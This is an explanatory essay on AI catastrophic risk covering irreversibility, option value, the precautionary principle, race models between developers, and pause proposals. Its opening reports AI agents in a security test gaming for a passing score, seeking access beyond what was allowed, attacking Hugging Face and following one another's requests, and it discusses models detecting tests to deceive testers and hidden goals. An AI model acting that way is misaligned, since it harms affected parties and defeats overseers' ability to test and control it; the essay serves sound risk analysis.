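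This is the clearest real example so far of the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill at security work, but the agents pursued a passing score and sought information and access that would help them get it. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A simple drive for self-preservation would not produce this behaviour, but it would make sense if an agent cared about the group's success, since Bostrom treats survival as only a means to an end.

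The report shows no sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or much beyond passing the test. But the investigators had only six days, relied heavily on another AI system to analyse the records, and had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork might explain why the agents followed one another's requests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents.

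### From today's systems to superintelligence

There is also encouraging evidence. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems that do research had mitigated ten alignment failures. If they can mitigate new failures too, safety research could speed up along with AI, and the risk would fall faster in models like Bostrom's. Anthropic also rates the risk from its Claude Opus 5.5 model as "low". The company has a commercial interest in that rating, but METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, which makes it easier to believe that current systems are not about to cause a catastrophe.

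A low risk rating can depend on what a system is unable to do. A model that could not take over even if it tried is safe in that respect whatever its goals, but this reassurance disappears as models become more capable. Fixing ten failures is weaker evidence about a goal that a system has hidden, because people can fix only the failures they have found.

The alarming evidence does not carry over easily to superintelligence either. That a model turns malicious after training on 6,000 bad examples does not show that it would pursue one goal for years, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Better training may remove such behaviour long before anyone builds a superintelligence. These experiments are strong evidence that training can produce goals nobody chose, but they fall far short of justifying the 99% confidence in every step that near-certain doom would require.

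Looking inside a model might eventually give developers better evidence than watching its behaviour. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect the toxic persona before their behavioural tests revealed any misalignment. But they had created the misalignment themselves and knew roughly what to look for. In a harder test, one team would give a capable model a hidden goal, and another would have to find it without hints, even after the model had learned to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

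## Irreversible outcomes and the case for waiting

A one-in-five chance that a new AI system has a harmful goal might be tolerable if its developers could always switch it off and try again. People who take the precautionary position think developers couldn't do this with a sufficiently capable system. An outcome is irreversible if no amount of money or effort could undo it.

### Three kinds of permanent loss

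Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible outcome. If humans permanently lost control to AI systems, people would still be alive, but the AI systems would run the world and people would have no way to take it back. If one group locked in its power for the long term, humans would still be in charge, but only that group and the heirs it chose.

How bad it would be to lose control to AIs depends on what people could still decide for themselves. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish a world where AIs hold political power but people largely run their own lives from one where people can no longer make meaningful choices. They count only the second as a failure to survive. Many people would call the first a catastrophe too, since people would be free only as long as the AIs allowed it.

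Lock-in can happen without a misaligned AI, and good alignment could even make it easier. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders, and dictators eventually die. A ruler with obedient AI systems in those jobs would face fewer refusals and could leave the systems instructions to follow after his death. Research that makes AI do what its owner intends lowers the risk of losing control to the AI, but not the risk that the owner will use it to harm others.

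Any of these losses could also happen gradually. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. Decisive risks are abrupt, like a nuclear war, while accumulative risks weaken many connected systems until a shock brings them down. Her example of an accumulative risk is a banking system in which banks ran down their cash reserves for decades but looked sound because they could borrow from one another. If armies, hospitals and payment systems came to depend on AI in a similar way, people might not notice when they passed the last point at which they could turn back.

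### When the first error is final

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and small risks of extinction add up when they are repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, which he calls his "Faust parameter". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2% each, a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than survival.

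Trial and error might work if weak systems fail first. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that flawed and badly trained AIs matter because they may attack and lose. Suppose developers release 50 systems that are too weak to take over, and each has a 10% chance of trying anyway. The chance of at least one failed attempt is then over 99%. But systems with similar training might all hold back for the same reason, and then there could be no warning.

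A warning shot also helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, that they may not. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they now had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that some people respond to a near miss with alarm, while others decide the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened.

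The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. OpenAI has since shelved one model and launched the next. This may be trial and error working as it should, but it is not evidence that the next error will be small.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why people should be more reluctant to take a step they can't undo. If a government floods a valley for a reservoir, it can't get the same valley back, but if it waits, it can still flood the valley next year. When the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has the additional benefit of keeping the choice open until it knows more, which economists call option value.

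Suppose that building a superintelligence now would be worth +100 if its goals are good, which has a probability of 0.8, and −400 if they are bad. The expected value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0

so building it is no better than giving up. Waiting costs 5. If the wait reveals which case holds, developers build only a good system, and the plan is worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble as before and have lost 5.

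The advantage of waiting depends on the bad launch being irreversible. If developers could recover from it with a loss of 20 instead of 400, launching immediately would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, slightly more than waiting for perfect information, so it would be sensible to learn about the system by trying it.

Most tests are neither perfect nor useless. Let d be the chance that a dangerous system fails a test and f the chance that a safe one does, and suppose developers scrap whatever fails. With the same stakes, waiting is worth

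80 × (d − f) − 5

If a test catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, waiting is worth 59. Even a poor test justifies the wait if the share of dangerous systems it fails exceeds the share of safe ones it fails by more than about six percentage points. But if dangerous systems learn to recognise the test and fail it only 12% of the time, waiting loses 3.4, because developers learn almost nothing from the delay.

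Häggström thinks current safety testing has this problem. Test results are trustworthy only if the system is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. He also points out that developers have to run a system to test it, which is itself a risk if the system is good at manipulating people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. Some of the danger therefore begins before launch, so Bostrom's pause with a finished system is not quite like leaving the valley alone.

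This objection applies to tests of behaviour, and developers might eventually learn more by looking inside a system. Anyone who asks for a delay should say what research would be done during it and what result would end it. A delay without such a plan still causes losses that are irreversible too, including the lives of people who die in the meantime.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which Andreessen blames for the lack of nuclear plants, has weak and strong versions. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection. Few people would object to this version, which leaves open how much protection is worth its cost. A strong version prohibits a potentially harmful activity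 until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. If a superintelligence might cure cancer, banning it might leave millions of people to die of the disease, so the principle rules out the ban as well. He thinks people who find the principle helpful are usually looking at the dangers of only one option.

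One reply is to restrict the principle to catastrophes. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain by gambling, and are rejecting options that could end in something intolerable. He took these conditions from John Rawls. The danger also has to be realistic, so that nobody has to give up an activity because of a far-fetched story. Sunstein himself later accepted narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm. He thinks it reasonable to pay extra to avoid such harm or to keep options open, as long as people also consider the cost and risks of the precaution.

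Superintelligence seems to meet Gardiner's condition about probabilities, since informed people's estimates of the risk range from a few per cent to near certainty. His condition about gains is harder to meet. Someone who expects to die of old age in ten years, but might live for centuries if the gamble succeeds, cares a great deal about the possible gains. For her, the worst case without AI is also death. The restricted principle is more useful if the aim is for humanity to survive. Both building and waiting could end in extinction, but waiting a few years is probably much less likely to do so unless other dangers are very high or safety research is making no progress.

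Vredenburgh raises the separate problem of deciding what counts as one choice. Suppose the rule forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a company releases 100 models, each with an independent risk of 0.1%. Every release complies, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. A regulator would approve every model if it judged them separately, but would stop the programme if it judged them together. The principle doesn't settle which approach is right, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the longer view, given their record on climate change.

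A natural fix would be to limit total risk, as a carbon budget limits a country's total emissions. Somebody would have to add up the risks across rival companies and decide who could use the remaining allowance. Nobody can measure those risks well enough yet, but a rough total would still be better than ignoring the problem.

### The doomed climber

The case for waiting assumes that safety work makes people safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that it might make them less safe. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it would only help her climb higher before she fell. A friend who knew she would fall should refuse, so that she breaks an ankle instead of her neck.

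Their argument about AI runs like this:

1. AI will at some point suffer a serious safety failure, such as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject.

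The premise that AI will certainly fail looks like the easiest to deny, and it gets the most thorough defence. The argument is that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer or an off switch. As AI grows more powerful, safety needs to be closer to perfect, and each step closer is harder to achieve. Hitting a bullseye a tenth the size of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, whereas doing damage takes no such precision. Using AI to improve safety would help, but the danger might still overtake it briefly, and with a very powerful system that could be enough.

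These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make failure certain. A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade adds up to only about 18% over all future time. If failure is uncertain, a safety measure can be worthwhile even if it would make a failure worse. If it makes failure ten times as deadly but reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 5%, it halves the expected number of deaths.

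The argument also focuses on the *first* failure, which can mislead, as a case its inventors discuss shows. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, yet of course you should save the village. The inventors reply that an early AI disaster, unlike the attack on the village, might lead people to prevent later ones. That is possible, but then the argument depends on whether a small disaster would stop the development of more dangerous AI. If development resumed after a pause, withholding the safety measure that could have prevented the small disaster would have done only harm.

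A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper argues that the safety measure people like Yudkowsky mainly want is a halt. In the story, that means asking the climber to come down. The paper's argument is strongest against safety work that makes AI more useful and so helps companies build the next system sooner, but it has little force against a halt that keeps AI from growing more powerful.

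*AI Survival Stories* explores the idea that a small disaster could save everyone. In its "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody bans more powerful AI, because nothing seems to have gone wrong, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper therefore recommends "accident leveraging", or using accidents to win support for a ban. The precedents are mixed. The Three Mile Island accident injured nobody but made it much harder to build nuclear plants in the United States, whereas cars kill over a million people a year and hardly anybody wants to ban them.

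Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of deadly accidents for the sake of a ban that might never come. AI companies could also dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a large one could come too late. Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a mere means. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. But they suggest in their original paper that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences beforehand, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. A legislator who chose liability for that reason would be allowing accidents in any ordinary sense.

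Sterri and Skjelbred argue for accelerating AI, at least for a while, as a precaution. They want AI to replace workers quickly so that angry workers around the world demand a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also warn that AI becomes harder to remove the more widely an economy uses it, which seems a serious flaw in a plan to prevent something irreversible.

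### Who may take the risk

Häggström begins his paper with a taxi ride. You are in the back with two members of your family when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. Unlike the driver, Altman does not ask the people whose lives are at stake. His product could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might put eight billion lives at risk, and nobody knows the odds.

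Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded in a report that this was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The test went ahead without the public being asked, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Häggström notes that Amodei, by contrast, put the risk from AI at 10 to 25% in 2023.

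A patient can refuse an operation. Applying the same rule to advanced AI would give every person on Earth a veto, and Häggström accepts that such a rule would stop nearly every large project, including many that made people richer. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He would also require companies to show that a system's risk is small before they release it.

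In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker objects that people impose risks of death on one another all the time. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a friend may pass on the flu. He concludes that the lack of permission can't settle whether AI's risks are acceptable, which depends on how large the risks and benefits are. He is right that people have no general duty to ask permission before putting others at risk. But societies tolerate driving partly because each trip carries a tiny risk and most people benefit from the roads, and they also make drivers pass a test and buy insurance. A company that thinks its product has even a 1% chance of killing everyone is asking to impose a far greater risk than drivers are allowed to.

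Bostrom's view suggests a harder question about majority votes to wait, because people who would gladly have taken the gamble may die without having agreed to the delay. It seems wrong to equate this with launching without permission, because a company that launches may kill healthy people who wanted no part in it, while a majority that votes to wait leaves the dying with the illness they already had. Still, voters who choose to wait owe the dying a reason, and the chance of learning how to launch safely is a good reason only if someone is trying to learn it.

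Polls suggest that many people would want to wait. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults on behalf of ControlAI, another campaign group. It found that 60% supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% wanted a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release.

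The American figure combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who never want one, so it shows support for the precautionary position but not for a permanent ban. Both surveys came from advocacy groups, and neither shows how people would answer if they thought waiting might deprive them of a cure for their own illness. The surveys also covered only two rich countries, which fall far short of the majority of the world's population that Häggström wants, and international surveys tend to find people in China and Indonesia more hopeful about AI than Americans are. Even a clear vote in Britain would not bind companies based in other countries, such as those in California or Shenzhen.

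## How competition between developers affects risk

A company in California that waited for better evidence of safety could not make a company in Shenzhen wait too. Many people who worry about advanced AI conclude that their own side should hurry. They argue like this:

1. If we stop, a rival will carry on and build it.
2. Whoever finishes first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. Our system would be safer than the rival's, or we would use its power better.

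One argument for racing is that "we" should build advanced AI first. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one advocate as writing, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In this argument, "we" usually means the United States, with China as the rival, but a company can make the same argument about its competitors.

### When the premises fail

A country that speeds up to beat a rival starts a race if the rival was not racing or would have stopped when it did. Uncertainty about the rival's plans also matters. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States could build a superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. American leaders who think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction will prefer the 10% risk. But someone who wants to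 avoid extinction above all should usually prefer to hold back. Holding back would be more dangerous only if a Chinese superintelligence had more than a 50% chance of escaping control, because 50% of 20% equals the 10% risk from building first.

There may also be many rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence. Each additional developer makes it more likely that someone will mistake a dangerous system for a safe one and launch it, so the least cautious developer may decide for everyone. Finishing first would help here only if the winner could then stop the others.

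It is uncertain whether building superintelligence first would give a lasting advantage over rivals. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. If finishing second means having worse products for a few months, developers have no good reason to risk a catastrophe to finish first.

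Competition can also make a developer's claim to be safer untrue. Suppose a careful company would normally run a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a reckless one 20%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes, both hurry, and their risks rise to 15% and 30%. The careful company then has to win at least two times in three to keep the overall risk no higher than 20%. Concerns about other developers have led people to start competing companies before. Fear of what Google might do with AI helped bring about OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic.

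Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory in the race could therefore end American democracy.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety teams would give up in order to win. Their model has these rules:

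- Each of n teams has a random ability c, somewhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

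Suppose there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own ability or the other's. (This could happen because a company can know its budget without knowing how hard AI is.) If both choose the same safety level, s, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra one-percentage-point risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5. The gain and loss balance at s = 0.5, so both teams choose that level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

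Cutting corners has not made either team more likely to win, and it has reduced each team's chance of a safe victory from 50% with full precautions to 25%. But if both took full precautions, either could still gain by taking slightly fewer.

The general results depend on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
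| Only its own ability | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's ability | Δ / e | 1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] |

Here x is the winner's ability, and Δ is its lead in ability over the next team. Safety can't go above 1, and the formulas for risk apply when µ is too small for any team to reach that limit. With µ at 1, and allowing for the limit where it matters, the risks are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
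|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer, because losing matters less. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks. But when each team knows only its own ability and µ is large, more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. In that case, with µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

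In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leader can keep its precautions if it is far ahead, but in a close race it must drop nearly all of them to stay in front. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader keeps a safety level of only 0.1.

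The model leaves out too much for these percentages to be forecasts. In the model, each team chooses once and can't respond to the others. Somebody always builds the AI, so the teams can't all decline. Precautions always slow a team down, although in reality carelessness can also cause delays, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The losers' systems never cause a disaster in the model, even if they launch later, and a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, even though a real one might kill everybody.

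*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such races. The researchers paired volunteers for a game in which a safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players did not play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict how they played either.

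Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated. It also left out the most important feature of an AI disaster, which is that the disaster would harm the other player too.

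### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if he expects the other to do the same.

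Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs for one side are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or only about 11%. But if racing while the rival holds back were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of q, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

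The risk of a disaster that also kills the winner can turn the second game into the first. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 if all goes well and 0 if there is a disaster. Once the chance of disaster is above one in six, racing alone is worth less than the 10 each side gets if both hold back. Each side then has a selfish reason to hold back if the other does, provided it believes the danger is real.

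Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad the disaster must be. In their model a state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

where P is its chance of winning if both pause, s is 0.85, and B measures how much racing improves its chances. Suppose the states are equally strong, losing is worth nothing, and speed matters a lot (B = 1.5). Both should then race if C is below about 1.6, and both should pause whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between those values they are in a stag hunt.

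Getting both states to pause is harder when one is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both pause, it should pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, but the rival should still race against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. So the leader's pausing may not be enough to make its rival pause, and it might also have to offer the rival a share of the benefits, which would lower W.

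These calculations depend on what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking it more seriously, and cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An American president who thinks loss of control is science fiction will see a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk.

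Companies may need less trust than states do, because they can watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. If it is moderate, the companies may either race or keep to a safe pace. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable.

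Profit-seeking companies would accept a lot of danger. Suppose two companies' profits grow by 6% a year if both race and 3% if both keep to the pace of safety work, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the companies do better by racing unless that risk is above 3% a year. Over 20 years, a 3% yearly risk adds up to about a 45% chance of disaster. Even perfect trust between the companies would not fix this, because they count only their own lost profits and not everyone else's lives.

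Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that can respond to each other can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. Real developers can respond, so the case for openness looks stronger, at least where there is a bargain.

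### War and sabotage

Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If winning would let a state overpower all the others, its rivals would have good reason to attack its data centres before it finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

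They add that an AI could gain a decisive advantage only by improving very quickly, since otherwise other states would keep up. Such rapid improvement would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage might keep the peace between states. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States can already threaten one another's AI projects with cyberattacks, so a state that tried to seize a monopoly on superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The three men say they are describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks.

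Deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other has done what it was warned not to do. A nuclear missile launch is easy to detect, but training a superintelligence might look much like training the next commercial chatbot. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly, and a misunderstanding at that point would be very dangerous.

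The same difficulty weakens Katzke and Futerman's hopes for a treaty. They expect inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, but the companies closest to superintelligence currently sell their most advanced models to the public and use them to help build the next ones. Inspectors could still count chips and measure electricity, but that would show only how much computing a company was doing, not why. These measurements would become less useful if better algorithms let developers manage with fewer chips.

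Fear of the rival could also outweigh all of this. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan describes an enmity above 1, where even a disaster is better than a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes enmity above 1, but it can produce double-digit risks even at 0.5.

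### The United States and China

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index compared the best American and Chinese chatbots by how users rated their answers. The American lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, using a wide range of benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Neither comparison covers models that companies have not released. Some of China's progress may come from learning from American models, in which case an American slowdown would slow China down too.

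Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a lead so that it could "cash in" part of it on safety. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, using all of a seven-month lead would cut a 20% risk to about 19%. With the burst of progress that Bostrom expects once a finished system exists, the risk would fall to about 13%. That would be a real gain, but the United States would get it only by letting China catch up. If AI sped up its own development, the leader might pull further ahead, but it would then give up more progress for each month it paused.

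American officials describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build advanced AI. Trump's 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to explain if it believes the winner will dominate the world.

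China's public statements put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers the use of AI in industry, science and public services. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that Americans and their associates invented nearly all of the story about a Chinese race to superintelligence. Many Americans made a similar mistake in 1960, when they believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union although the United States was ahead.

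This evidence is limited, because a country that is behind has good reason to call for cooperation whatever it privately intends, and China could keep a military project secret for a while. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a ban point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence along with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plan is not a national programme, though it might become one if Chinese leaders came to believe that America was racing to dominate them. The claim that China will carry on whatever the United States does is therefore much less certain than its supporters suggest, and if the United States raced because it believed the claim, it could push China into racing too.

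### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer citing its rivals when it loosened a safety commitment. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

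Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety.

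The argument is partly right, because a company that stopped for years would lose customers, researchers and influence. But it could still do safety research on the models it already had. Anthropic also earns more if it doesn't pause, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about rivals rather than revenue.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If every developer adopted that rule, nobody would pause in a close race. The racing model predicts that, when abilities are public, developers cut safety most in close races. A promise to pause if the others did would work better in a stag hunt, since each company could make it without fear of stopping alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no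 company can slow down without help from regulators. A company might say this in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both it would like its rivals to slow down. Once a rule was in force, a company in a stag hunt would keep to it as long as it could see the others doing so, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would look for ways to cheat.

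## Pauses, agreements and selective acceleration

Few companies want to slow down alone, so most proposals for a pause are meant to make several stop at once. The proposals differ in what they would stop and in the conditions for restarting it. In 2026 some companies slowed down without an agreement, usually for weeks at a time.

### What the proposals ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No major developer stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

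The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asks for an open-ended ban on building superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Yudkowsky and Soares want their treaty to restrict even small amounts of computing power. Their book suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the best chips of 2024, about as many as one server holds, without international monitoring.

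In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to halt development. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with nearly the access of an employee, to confirm that the companies had done this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states.

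*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines an American law based on these ideas. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, and the government could block its training or release. The most unusual provision is a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) to help build a better one.

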